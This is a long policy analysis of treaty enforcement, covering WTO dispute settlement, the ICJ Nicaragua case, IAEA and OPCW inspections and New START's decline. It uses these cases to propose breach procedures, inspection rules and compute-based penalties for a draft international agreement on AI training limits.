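Only governments can bring WTO cases. A case begins with consultations. If those fail, the complaining government asks the Dispute Settlement Body, where all WTO members sit, for a panel, usually of three trade experts. The accused state can block the first request but not the second. On 24 November 2026, for example, the United States objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American import duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

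Either side can appeal the panel's ruling. The members then adopt the final ruling unless all of them, including the winner, object, so adoption is "virtually automatic" (Hinrich Foundation, 2017). The loser gets a reasonable period to change its measures. If the governments disagree about whether the changes go far enough, a compliance panel decides. If the loser still hasn't complied, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, and arbitrators settle any disagreement about the amount.

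| Stage | Formal or usual time |
|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days |
| Setting up the panel | 45 days |
| Panel ruling | About 7 months |
| Appeal and adoption | 3 to 4 months |
| Reasonable period to comply | Usually 8 to 15 months |
| Compliance panel | 90 days |
| Arbitration on the amount | 60 days |

On this timetable, a complainant that won its case could retaliate roughly two and a half to three years after filing. The Cato Institute (2019) found that cases stayed close to the official time limits in the early years, but that many limits later lapsed in practice.

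### Why the cap matters

WTO retaliation must be equivalent to the trade harm that the breach causes. If an illegal tariff costs Brazil's exporters $200 million a year, Brazil may block about $200 million a year of the violator's trade until the violator complies. Brazil normally gets nothing for harm done before the compliance deadline.

The cap keeps disputes from escalating, and it makes governments more willing to accept a court in the first place. The United States insisted on it in its case against Antigua, where USTR's *U.S. Oral Statement* (2007) rejected any suggestion that Antigua was entitled to a punitive award. (USTR is the American trade office.)

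The cap also lets a state keep breaching if it is willing to accept the retaliation. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $500 million a year to the government that imposed it, because it pleases voters in a few important districts. If retaliation takes away $200 million a year in trade, the government is still $300 million a year ahead. If it complies after three years of litigation, just before retaliation starts, it has gained $1.5 billion and lost nothing. The United States followed this logic when it kept its 2002 steel tariffs for twenty months.

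Legal scholars disagree about whether a government should be able to pay compensation or accept retaliation instead of complying with a ruling. Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that it should when complying would harm it more than it would help the other side. John Jackson argued that a ruling creates a duty to comply, and that retaliation is only a temporary measure until the losing government does. Jackson's view fits the treaty text better, under which full compliance is preferable to either compensation or retaliation. But a government that can withstand retaliation can still choose it over compliance, as the United States has done.

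### Antigua's unused right

Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean state with fewer than 100,000 people, had a large online gambling industry that depended on American customers. It complained in 2003 that American law shut its companies out. A panel ruled in its favor in 2004, and an American appeal failed the next year. Lumsden (2018) reports that the United States had until April 2006 to change its laws and did not.

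The two governments then argued about the amount. Antigua claimed $3.4 billion and the United States said $500,000, according to InformationWeek's *Antigua Wins Another Round In Online Gambling Fight With U.S.* In December 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million a year. The figure was this low mainly because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening up only online betting on horse races, where its law favoured American companies. One of the three arbitrators disagreed with that assumption.

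The winner of a dispute is supposed to retaliate in the same sector as the breach if it can. The arbitrators accepted that this was not "practicable or effective" for Antigua and let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead (award quoted in *The Gambling Arbitration*, International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2007). Antigua could then sell American films, music and software without paying the owners. WTO members gave final permission in 2013, but Lumsden found that Antigua had still not used it in 2018.

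A small economy has few trade benefits to withdraw. American exports were about $1.6 trillion in 2007, so $21 million was roughly one dollar in every 80,000. Higher tariffs would mostly have made food and machinery more expensive for Antiguans. Selling films would have required a business to run the sales and a way to keep them under the cap, and customers abroad would still have faced their own countries' copyright laws. Antigua also relied on American tourists and investors, so it had good reason not to provoke Washington.

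Antigua tried to negotiate a payment instead. In 2017 its government told other WTO members that its losses had passed $200 million, which matches ten years at $21 million a year, and that the United States had offered less than $2 million (IP-Watch, 2017). Antigua said it had spent much more than that on bringing the case. The United States replied that it had offered generous access to other service markets in return for removing gambling from its commitments. The United States had no need to improve its offer because it had no retaliation to fear.

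### Brazil's threat over cotton

Brazil had more trade concessions to withdraw. In 2002 it challenged American subsidies to cotton farmers and government guarantees for export loans. The WTO ruled against the United States in 2005 and again in 2008, and arbitrators set the terms of retaliation in August 2009, according to The Hagstrom Report's *History of the Brazil-U.S. cotton case*. The amount of retaliation allowed varied each year with the size of the loan guarantees, and was about $830 million for 2010.

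In March 2010 Brazil published a list of about a hundred American products to tax, including cars and wheat, and prepared to suspend patents and copyrights. This gave companies outside the cotton industry a reason to complain to Washington. In April the two governments agreed on a fund for Brazil's cotton sector, and Brazil put off its retaliation for sixty days (USTR's *U.S., Brazil Agree on Memorandum of Understanding* (2010)). A longer truce followed in June. The United States paid $147 million a year and, according to Good Authority's *Why the deal to pay Brazil $300 million just to keep U.S. cotton subsidies is bad for the WTO*, kept subsidising its farmers in breach of the rules.

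The payments stopped in 2013, when the American law behind them expired. The two governments settled in October 2014. The United States paid a final $300 million, bringing the total to roughly $750 million, and tightened its loan guarantees. Brazil gave up its right to retaliate. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also promised not to challenge American cotton subsidies while the 2014 farm law was in force.

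The threat changed some American policy. The 2014 farm law took cotton out of the main crop subsidy programmes, partly because of the case. But in 2018, after Brazil had given up its leverage, Congress put cotton back in under the name "seed cotton". Cotton growers in Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had also suffered from the subsidies. They got none of the money because their governments had not brought the case and, as Good Authority points out, the WTO has no public prosecutor to bring one for them.

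### How one member switched off the system

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven judges serving four-year terms, and three of them hear each appeal. WTO members choose the judges by consensus, so any one member can block an appointment. The United States has blocked every appointment since 2017. The Appellate Body lost its quorum of three judges on 11 December 2019, and the last judge's term ended in 2020.

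This also lets a losing government block a panel's ruling, because members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. The government can appeal to a court with no judges, which trade lawyers call "appealing into the void." The deadline for complying then never begins, and the winner never gets permission to retaliate.

Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five American complaints about the Appellate Body: its judges missed the 90-day limit for appeals, stayed on after their terms had ended, gave opinions on issues they did not need to decide, reviewed members' domestic law, and treated their own past rulings as precedent. Some of these complaints were fair. Late rulings were common, and members had no practical way to correct an interpretation they disliked, because doing so takes a three-quarters majority in an organisation that avoids voting. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David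 Walker, drafted guidelines that dealt with most of the complaints, but the United States rejected them. It may not have trusted the judges to follow them, but by then it also benefited from having no court.

The Biden administration continued to block appointments to the court. At the November 2026 meeting, 132 members proposed filling the vacancies, and the proposal failed for the 102nd time. The United States said it had identified 56 cases of the court overstepping its powers between 2000 and 2019.

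The newest published count of appeals into the void is 32, as of April 2025, a figure the encyclopedia entry *Appellate Body* attributes to the WTO. At least two more rulings have been appealed this way since. Indonesia filed an appeal notice in a dispute with the EU in November 2025. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that American tax credits for clean energy projects that use domestic materials broke three WTO agreements (Naidu (2026), *Into the Void*). The United States appealed in February and announced the appeal at the same meeting where it blocked new judges for the 95th time (Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

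Other governments use the gap too. The EU repeatedly offered Indonesia a substitute appeal procedure in a case about raw materials, and Indonesia chose the void, according to EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026). (EEAS is the EU's diplomatic service.)

### The substitute court

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which they send appeals to arbitrators instead. The arbitrators are drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). Members include the EU, China, Japan, Britain and Brazil. The MPIA participants' *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) does not list the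 United States, India, Indonesia or South Korea. The 60 percent figure overstates the arrangement's reach, because the MPIA applies only to disputes in which both sides are members.

The arrangement has heard very few appeals. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* examines two early arbitrations, one about Colombia's duties on frozen fries and one about Türkiye's rules on medicines. Türkiye is not a member of the arrangement and made a separate agreement with the EU for that case. In July 2025 arbitrators ruled largely for the EU in a dispute with China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. According to JD Supra, they reversed important parts of the panel's reasoning and found that China's policy broke WTO rules. China lost under an appeal procedure it had chosen to accept, although by staying out it could have kept the option of blocking rulings by appealing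 to the defunct Appellate Body.

Reform of the original system has stalled. Members missed their own 2024 deadline, and the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026 ended without consensus on reform (Bruegel (2026)). Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026) finds agreement only on improving poorer countries' access to dispute settlement, though the details remain in dispute. Members held information sessions in the autumn, including one on making panel rulings final. But governments have been preoccupied with wars, energy prices and tariffs, and Trade β Blog's *Subscriber note. Taking stock* (2026) reports no real progress by October.

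### What the compliance rate leaves out

Before 2019, most governments that lost WTO disputes eventually complied. In 2007 Bruce Wilson, then head of the WTO's legal affairs division, reviewed the first twelve years of disputes and found that nearly every losing government had said it would comply and that most had already done so. WTO officials have often put the compliance rate at about 90 percent. These figures include governments that complied years late and some that made the smallest change they could defend.

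Nobody has a comparable figure for the years since, and the old method would now be misleading. Suppose twenty governments lose panel rulings. Ten accept the result, and nine of those comply. The other ten appeal to a body that can no longer hear cases, so they have no binding ruling to comply with. The old method would still give a compliance rate of 90 percent, although only nine of the twenty governments, or 45 percent, had changed anything.

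The American tariffs of 2025 and 2026 hardly appear in such a rate either, because most have never reached a final ruling. Brazil's complaint concerns duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent, with some exemptions. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer functions. Governments know this, which may be why they brought only 13 new WTO disputes in 2025, three more than the year before (MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026)), despite the largest rise in American tariffs for generations. Many negotiated with Washington instead. China retaliated without WTO permission, and by April 2025 its tariffs on American goods had reached 125 percent, while American tariffs on Chinese goods stood at 145 percent. The two governments agreed a truce in May. Without a working procedure, the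 only limit on retaliation was the damage each side was doing to itself. The WTO (2026) reports that the stock of tariffs and other trade restrictions worldwide has since reached a record.

An AI agreement should therefore require records of how many suspected breaches reach a final ruling, how long that takes, and how many rulings governments obey.

### Which AI benefits members could withhold

Proportionate retaliation needs a benefit that members can withdraw in small amounts and give back later. Shared computing time fits best:

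| Benefit | How finely members can adjust it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Time on shared computing clusters | By the hour | Matters little to a state with plenty of its own chips |
| New chip supplies | By the shipment | Costs the supplier's companies sales, and older chips keep working |
| Foreign cloud services | By customer or type of use | Hurts hospitals and businesses that did nothing wrong |
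| Shared models and safety research | Hardly at all once a state has a copy | Could make the violator's own systems less safe |

Inspections and data on chip locations should never be on this list. If a state retaliated for a breach by keeping inspectors out, everyone would know less about the breach.

Suspending a state's access to shared computing power is a good response to a late report. Suppose a state is late with its 90-day update to the MIRI draft's chip register, and the others spend $2 million on extra inspections to make sure nothing is hidden. If the state's share of a common cluster is 10,000 H100s, and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the share is worth $480,000 a day. Suspending it for about four days would match the harm. The state's ministries would notice the loss, but it would not be large enough to make the state consider leaving.

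The cotton case suggests that a capped penalty may not deter a rich government. One that files late every quarter would lose $8 million a year, which is little to pay for keeping inspectors poorly informed. The cap should apply only to the first late report or two, and then the penalty should rise with each one.

The cap also depends on others noticing every breach. Most trade violations are published laws, so exporters find them easily, but a state can hide chips. If inspectors caught only 40 percent of breaches that each did $2 million of harm, a $2 million penalty would cost the violator an average of $800,000 per breach. The penalty would have to be $5 million for that average to match the harm.

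Small members of an AI agreement would have the same problem as Antigua. Kenya, for example, has no chips to withhold from the United States. In 2002 Mexico proposed letting a WTO member transfer its right to retaliate to another member, and under that rule Antigua could have sold its right. In an AI agreement, it would be simpler for the technical body to suspend the violator's share of the common cluster, whichever member had complained.

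### Why this fails for a forbidden training run

A fast WTO case takes 28 months. In that time, the 100,000-chip site from the earlier examples could perform about 2.9 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 2,900 times the MIRI draft's training limit. If the remedy covered only future conduct, the state would have to stop training, but it would already have the model.

Arbitrators also could not put a dollar value on the harm from a forbidden AI model. They struggled to do so in the online gambling dispute, where the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of 6,800. With a forbidden model, one government might claim trillions of dollars in lost security while the other said the model was harmless.

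Retaliating in kind would be worse. If the United States trained a model at ten times the limit, the equivalent response would be letting China do the same. That would restore the balance between them but double the number of dangerous models. A central ban on training needs penalties that the parties fix in advance, without waiting to measure the harm.

### Appointment rules that no member can block

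WTO panels kept working after 2019, when the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals, even though both belonged to the same organisation and faced the same hostile member. The difference lies in how their judges are appointed. If the two sides in a dispute cannot agree on panellists within 20 days, either can ask the WTO's Director-General to appoint them. The Appellate Body had no such fallback. Because the two cases are closely comparable, they are good evidence that a default appointment rule protects a court from a hostile member.

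If the two-member Executive Council in the MIRI draft had to agree on the judges of an AI court, the United States or China could leave every seat empty by withholding its agreement. The parties could instead create three lists of arbitrators. The United States and China would each nominate five people for their own lists, and the other parties would nominate nine for the third. The United States and China could each strike two of the nine, which would leave at least five. For every case, the court would draw one name from each list at random. If a government failed to fill its list within sixty days, an outside official, such as the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, would fill it.

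The treaty should also say that arbitrators finish the cases they have started, even after their terms end. The Appellate Body relied on its own working procedures for this, and the United States made that one of its five complaints. If an appeal produces no decision within, say, thirty days, the first ruling should become final. A wrong ruling might occasionally stand, but the losing state would no longer benefit from leaving the appeal court without members.

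A superpower may object that it could never restrain such a court. The American complaints about the Appellate Body deserve an answer, because a government that cannot lawfully correct judges will look for other ways to stop them. The treaty could let the United States and China overrule an interpretation if both agree, so that neither could use this power alone to escape a ruling. The change would apply only to future cases and leave the result of the current case in place.

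## Deciding that an AI agreement has been broken, and acting on it

A breach procedure must specify who may complain, who establishes the facts, who declares a breach and who acts on it. An accused government can escape the consequences if it controls even one of these steps. Governments have assigned these steps to courts, technical agencies and councils of member states, and each arrangement has shown a different weakness.

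### A court without an enforcer

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA laid mines in Nicaraguan harbours. On 6 April 1984 the United States told the UN that it no longer accepted the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction over disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. Nicaragua sued at the court three days later. The judges held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised in 1946. In May they ordered it to stop obstructing the ports while the case continued.

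The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985. In June 1986 the court ruled that it had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua and owed compensation, and Washington rejected the judgment. The UN Charter lets a winning state ask the Security Council to enforce a ruling. In October eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, and the United States vetoed it. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case in 1991.

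The court could declare a breach without American consent, but only the Security Council could enforce the judgment, and the United States had a veto there. China could also veto enforcement of an AI agreement that relied on the Security Council. The court also has no inspectors, and it took more than two years to reach its judgment.

### An agency that refers cases upward

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency establish the facts, and the agency's Board of Governors, made up of 35 states, decides whether there has been a breach. No state has a veto on the Board. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the agency does not enforce its findings itself, but the Board can refer a case to the Security Council.

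The case against Iran began in August 2002, when an opposition group exposed secret nuclear work there. The inspectors followed it up without any government having to lodge a formal complaint. The Board declared a breach only in September 2005 and referred the case to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, more than four years after the exposure. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran and held back the referral as a threat. Russia and China supported the referral when the Board voted, probably because three years of inspection reports were harder to dismiss than an American accusation would have been.

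On 12 June 2025 the Board again declared Iran in breach, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. Israel had prepared the attack well in advance, so the vote did not cause it. Still, the governors of an AI agency might hesitate to declare a breach if they thought another government would treat their finding as permission to attack.

### An inspection right that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under Article IX, any party can demand a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site in another party's territory. The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the team lands. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, has twelve hours to stop an inspection it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the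 treaty's scope. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. The accused state can shield unrelated secrets, and an annex gives it up to 108 hours after the team lands to let inspectors into the site.

No state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Members preferred ad hoc missions, including several to Syria. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, say that states tend not to demand formal inspections of a violator backed by a great power. An accuser may also have to reveal its intelligence sources, and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

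In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

The OPCW would also struggle to carry out a challenge inspection quickly. In 2025, 51 parties had not named an airport or other entry point for inspectors, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies for the teams. An AI agreement should make states provide visas, entry points and flight clearances before they receive any shared computing time.

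The OPCW's members eventually punished Syria. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave it 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities, but Syria did not do so. OPCW (2021) cites the rule that allowed all the members, meeting as the Conference, to respond by suspending Syria's rights. Syria Direct reports that the Conference voted after failing to reach consensus. The German broadcaster DW reported 87 votes in favour, 15 against and 34 abstentions, well over the required two-thirds of votes cast. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that Syria could no longer vote, stand for election or hold office in the organisation, and that the OPCW had never suspended a member before.

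Russia, Syria's main protector, could not block the decision because it has no veto in the Conference. But the vote came years after the attacks, which DW dates to between 2015 and 2018. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty "largely symbolic". Syria began to cooperate fully only after rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites, where the OPCW found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, and the Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, according to Newsday.

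### How the MIRI draft assigns the four decisions

Scher and colleagues based much of the MIRI draft's procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortened some of the deadlines. Under Article XI of the draft, any party can raise a concern. The accused state must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the chemical treaty allows. Under Article X, a party with credible information can also request a challenge inspection. If the agreement's own Executive Council approves, the accused state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. At most 20 of these inspections a year can take place on any one party's territory.

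If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what Article XII calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI hardware.

| | Who may complain | Who finds the facts | Who declares a breach | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
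| International Court of Justice | A state, if both sides accept jurisdiction | The judges, from the parties' evidence | The judges, by majority | The Security Council |
| Atomic agency | Nobody needs to | Inspectors | 35-member Board, with no veto | The Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any party | Inspectors | 41-member Executive Council | The Conference of all members, or the UN in grave cases |
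| MIRI draft | Any party | Technical body and inspectors | Executive Council, initially the US and China | The Executive Council, or any party under Article XII |

### The accused can block the finding

A challenge inspection under the MIRI draft needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory or of an ally's. The accused state must also approve the inspectors, so even a state without a Council seat could stall. The technical body is supposed to keep lists of approved inspectors, but these would prevent stalling only if no state could strike names after an accusation.

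The draft has no separate voting rule for declaring a breach. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" Council decisions but does not define the word. A finding that leads to sanctions is probably proactive, and nothing in Article III bars the accused from voting. On the most likely reading, China and the United States could each block a finding against itself. A lawyer could argue that a finding of fact is not proactive, but then the draft would have no voting rule for it.

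The joint US-Russian commissions that oversaw the START nuclear treaties also decided by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report that the two governments settled their disputes over the first treaty through its commission and other diplomatic channels. Under New START, however, Russia had not met the United States in the commission since October 2021, and in January 2023 Washington on its own declared a breach. Consensus works when both sides want to solve the problem, but that is also when they least need a formal procedure.

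Under the draft, both powers also verify independently. Article X has each run its own intelligence effort and requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered. A Chinese veto would therefore not stop American officials from learning about a suspicious site, though they might still be unable to see inside it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

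When rival states each verify compliance themselves, other states also have to choose between their accounts. In February 2003 the United States presented the Security Council with intelligence about Iraqi weapons programmes, and the intelligence turned out to be wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 33 arms control treaties, think governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral inspectorate's findings as political. If China vetoed an inspection, the United States could still suspend its own limits or act under Article XII, but it would have no neutral finding to show its allies.

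### Repairs, and what they cost

Excluding the accused from the vote works in the OPCW's Executive Council because dozens of other members remain. On a two-member Council, it would leave the accuser as the only judge. Negotiators could add five states elected by the other parties and let three of those five declare a breach when one superpower accuses the other. Each superpower would worry about how many of the five its rival could bribe or threaten. The three-arbitrator court proposed earlier for trade-style disputes would avoid elections, but if the American and Chinese nominees disagreed, one neutral arbitrator would decide the case. It would be hard to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept either version.

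Reversed consensus would let an inspection go ahead unless both the United States and China voted to stop it. Either country could then send inspectors to any site in the other, including military sites, and might do so just to collect secrets. The yearly cap of 20 inspections limits this danger, but the draft reserves none of them for particular states, so a government with something to hide could ask friendly states to use up its quota early in the year. Reserving half for the rival superpower would prevent that.

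Both countries accepted a similar rule when they joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the reduced willingness to join may be tolerable. But in 1998 Congress authorised the president to refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. An AI agreement would have to rule out such exemptions, and some senators would vote against it for that reason.

A third repair is an inspection that starts automatically when monitoring equipment detects something wrong, such as a camera going dark or a site drawing far more power than its declared work needs. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour this approach because no government has to make an accusation. The main drawback is false alarms. If equipment checked 500 sites every day and gave a false alarm once in a thousand checks, it would trigger about 180 needless inspections a year. The first response should therefore be limited, such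 as a check by inspectors already stationed at the site, with a full inspection only if they cannot explain the reading.

Judging these readings takes expertise that governments may struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the nuclear and chemical agencies at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, against $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. Automatic triggers also work mainly at declared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous training needs less hardware, finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail. The agreement would therefore still need a way for states and whistleblowers to start an inspection.

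Reversed consensus for inspections is the best of the three repairs to demand first. It applies equally to both superpowers and lets inspectors establish the facts, while leaving the more contentious decision on a breach for later. Negotiators could then offer a choice between the enlarged Council and the arbitrators for that decision. If the superpowers refused both, the agreement could at least require inspectors to publish their findings, so that a veto could not hide them.

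### Whether the text should authorise force

Article XII lets a single party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Except in emergencies, it should try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council first. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the party must publicly state its targets and the conditions for stopping. The party may not seek territory or regime change, and other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

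Scher and colleagues argue that governments will act against a mortal threat whatever a treaty says, and that an explicit clause on force deters cheating more clearly and lets the parties limit its use. The argument is strongest for smaller states. A government considering a secret project would know that others had agreed to stop it, and roughly how.

But the clause would be easy to abuse. Article II presumes that any unauthorised AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence. Evidence of a training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP could therefore bring a state under Article XII, even if its engineers wanted a better translation model. The attacker judges the evidence first, and if it sits on the Executive Council, it can probably veto any later finding that it acted wrongly. The 1960 treaty guaranteeing Cyprus's independence gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each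 the right to act alone to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey relied on that right when it invaded in 1974, and it still has troops there.

The clause also fits poorly with the UN Charter, which prohibits force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article XII relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments reject. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that even supplying weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack, and training a model is further from one. Article 103 makes Charter obligations override those in any other treaty, so the parties could not make an unlawful strike lawful by agreeing to Article XII. States outside the agreement would not have consented to it in any case.

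Between the United States and China, a threat of force would be either empty or extremely dangerous, because both have nuclear weapons. Finke expects that, unless the parties can shut down each other's AI infrastructure, great powers will comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. The agreement would be better if it left out force and stated that it does not affect the parties' rights under the Charter. That would deter small states somewhat less, but governments could join without agreeing in advance to strikes on their own territory. If the superpowers insisted on keeping Article XII, it should at least require a finding by neutral inspectors before any attack.

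### One disputed training run, day by day

Suppose a company secretly trains a model on 1,000 H100s in a country without a seat on the Executive Council. Under the earlier assumptions, the run would take 29 days to reach the MIRI limit. On day 5, an engineer tells American officials, who first ask the host government to explain. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decisions, so the timeline allows two days for each decision, and three days for the inspectors' work.

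| Day | What happens | Share of the limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training starts | 0% |
| 5 | The United States raises its concern | 17% |
| 6.5 | The host acknowledges it, at the 36-hour deadline | 22% |
| 10 | The host replies that the building is a weather-forecasting centre | 35% |
| 12 | The Executive Council approves an inspection | 41% |
| 13 | Inspectors enter | 45% |
| 16 | They report an undeclared cluster and a training run | 55% |
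| 18 | The Council declares a breach and orders the chips off | 62% |
| 29 | The run would have reached the limit | 100% |

The finding comes eleven days before the run reaches the limit, although the host would still have a partly trained model unless inspectors secured it. The procedure takes thirteen days, so the finding would have come too late if the engineer had waited until day 17 to send the tip-off. It would also come too late if the chips ran faster. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, based on lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the hardware, the run would reach the limit around day 12, before the inspectors got in. If the site were in China, the Chinese government could end the procedure on day 12 by voting against the inspection.

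Reversed consensus would make this much shorter. The United States could skip the request for an explanation and demand an inspection on day 5, and the team would enter on day 6. A cluster of 1,000 chips outside a declared facility already breaks the sixteen-chip rule, so the inspectors could report a breach as soon as they had counted the chips. If they could also order the power shut off, the run would stop at about 21 percent of the limit.

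At a large monitored site, even that would be too slow. A run on 10,000 H100s would reach the limit in just under three days, before the host's explanation was due, and one on 100,000 would take only hours. The chips must therefore be shut off before any hearing. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires a shutdown when the technical body cannot verify what the chips are doing, but either Executive Council member can veto the body's decisions. The agreement should instead let inspectors at the site cut the power immediately. Arbitrators would have to rule within 72 hours, and the power would stay off until they did unless the United States and China both agreed to restore it. At the rental price used earlier, $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for three days would cost about $14 million, which the other parties could reimburse if the arbitrators found no breach.

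## Noticing that compliance is declining before anyone leaves

Inspectors who can switch off chips can deal with a sudden breach, but a gradual decline in compliance is harder to act on because each step is small and usually has an innocent explanation. A ministry that reports late may be short of staff, and a government that postpones a meeting may be busy with an election. Most of these steps still leave a record, which other members can use to spot a decline well before anyone gives notice of withdrawal.

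### The signs, and the order they come in

Decay often runs roughly in this order:

- Reports arrive late, or on time but with less in them.
- Dues go unpaid. In 2017 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had to cancel the first meeting of their expert group on autonomous weapons because several governments were in arrears.
- The state postpones meetings.
- Inspectors wait longer for access, and eventually the state turns them away.
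- The state disputes what the treaty's terms cover, as Russia did over the range of one missile under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty.
- The state openly suspends the treaty.

States can skip steps or take them in another order. Azerbaijan stopped sending submissions to the Council of Europe while remaining a party. Russia kept reporting on time under New START until the week it suspended the treaty.

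### New START, from a paused inspection to expiry

New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the two sides checked these limits by exchanging lists of their weapons and telling each other when weapons moved. Each side could also make 18 short-notice inspections a year, and at ten of them inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. A joint commission had to meet at least twice a year.

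The first sign came in March 2020, when the two governments jointly paused inspections because of the pandemic. Nobody had much reason at the time to see the pause as evidence of decline. In February 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, they extended it for five years with the pause still in place. That summer they began discussing how to restart inspections but could not agree.

Russia took the first hostile step in August 2022. After the United States gave notice of an inspection, Russia closed all its sites to inspectors, citing a clause that temporarily exempts particular facilities. It said restarting inspections would give the United States "unilateral advantages", because sanctions made it hard for Russian inspectors to travel. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States objected that Russia had not named a specific problem at any site. Russia still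 supplied its data that September and declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit.

In November 2022 Russia postponed a New START commission meeting in Cairo the day before it was due to start, then missed the treaty's 45-day deadline for holding it. The United States declared Russia in breach in January 2023. Russia announced on 21 February that it was suspending the treaty, and a week later it stopped sending data.

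| Date | Sign | Response available |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | Joint pause in inspections | Set a restart date that applies unless both sides agree to wait |
| Mid-2021 | No agreement on restarting | Settle travel and health rules in the commission |
| August 2022 | Russia refuses an inspection | Guarantee visas and flights for Russian inspectors, and ask which sites are exempt |
| November 2022 | Russia postpones the commission | Offer another venue within the 45 days |
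| January 2023 | US finding of a breach | Withhold a benefit until one inspection takes place |
| February 2023 | Russia suspends the treaty and ends data exchange | Withhold American data, or suspend the treaty in return |
| September 2025 | Russia offers to keep the limits for one more year | Accept, in return for renewed data exchange |

Washington saw each of these steps as it happened but lacked a response that mattered to Russia, so better detection would not have saved the inspections. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that the United States proposed an emergency commission meeting in March 2023, which Russia promptly rejected. The United States also withheld its own data that month, and from June it stopped notifying Russia of changes to its forces. Russia did not resume its side of the exchange. It could still learn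 a good deal about American forces from published budgets and congressional hearings, so it probably lost less than Washington did.

The war in Ukraine was the main reason nuclear inspections did not resume. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said it was impossible to discuss nuclear stability while ignoring the war, and after the invasion of February 2022 an offer on visas was unlikely to reopen the sites. The best time to set a restart date was two years before the invasion, when neither side would have given up much by agreeing to one. An AI agreement should require a restart date for every pause.

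Russia said throughout that it would respect the treaty's limits. The State Department was highly confident that Russia did not exceed them on a large scale in 2024, but thought Russia may have gone slightly over 1,550 warheads for part of the year. Satellites can find missiles but cannot count the warheads inside. They would leave a similar gap in monitoring an AI agreement, because they can find a data centre but cannot tell whether its chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model.

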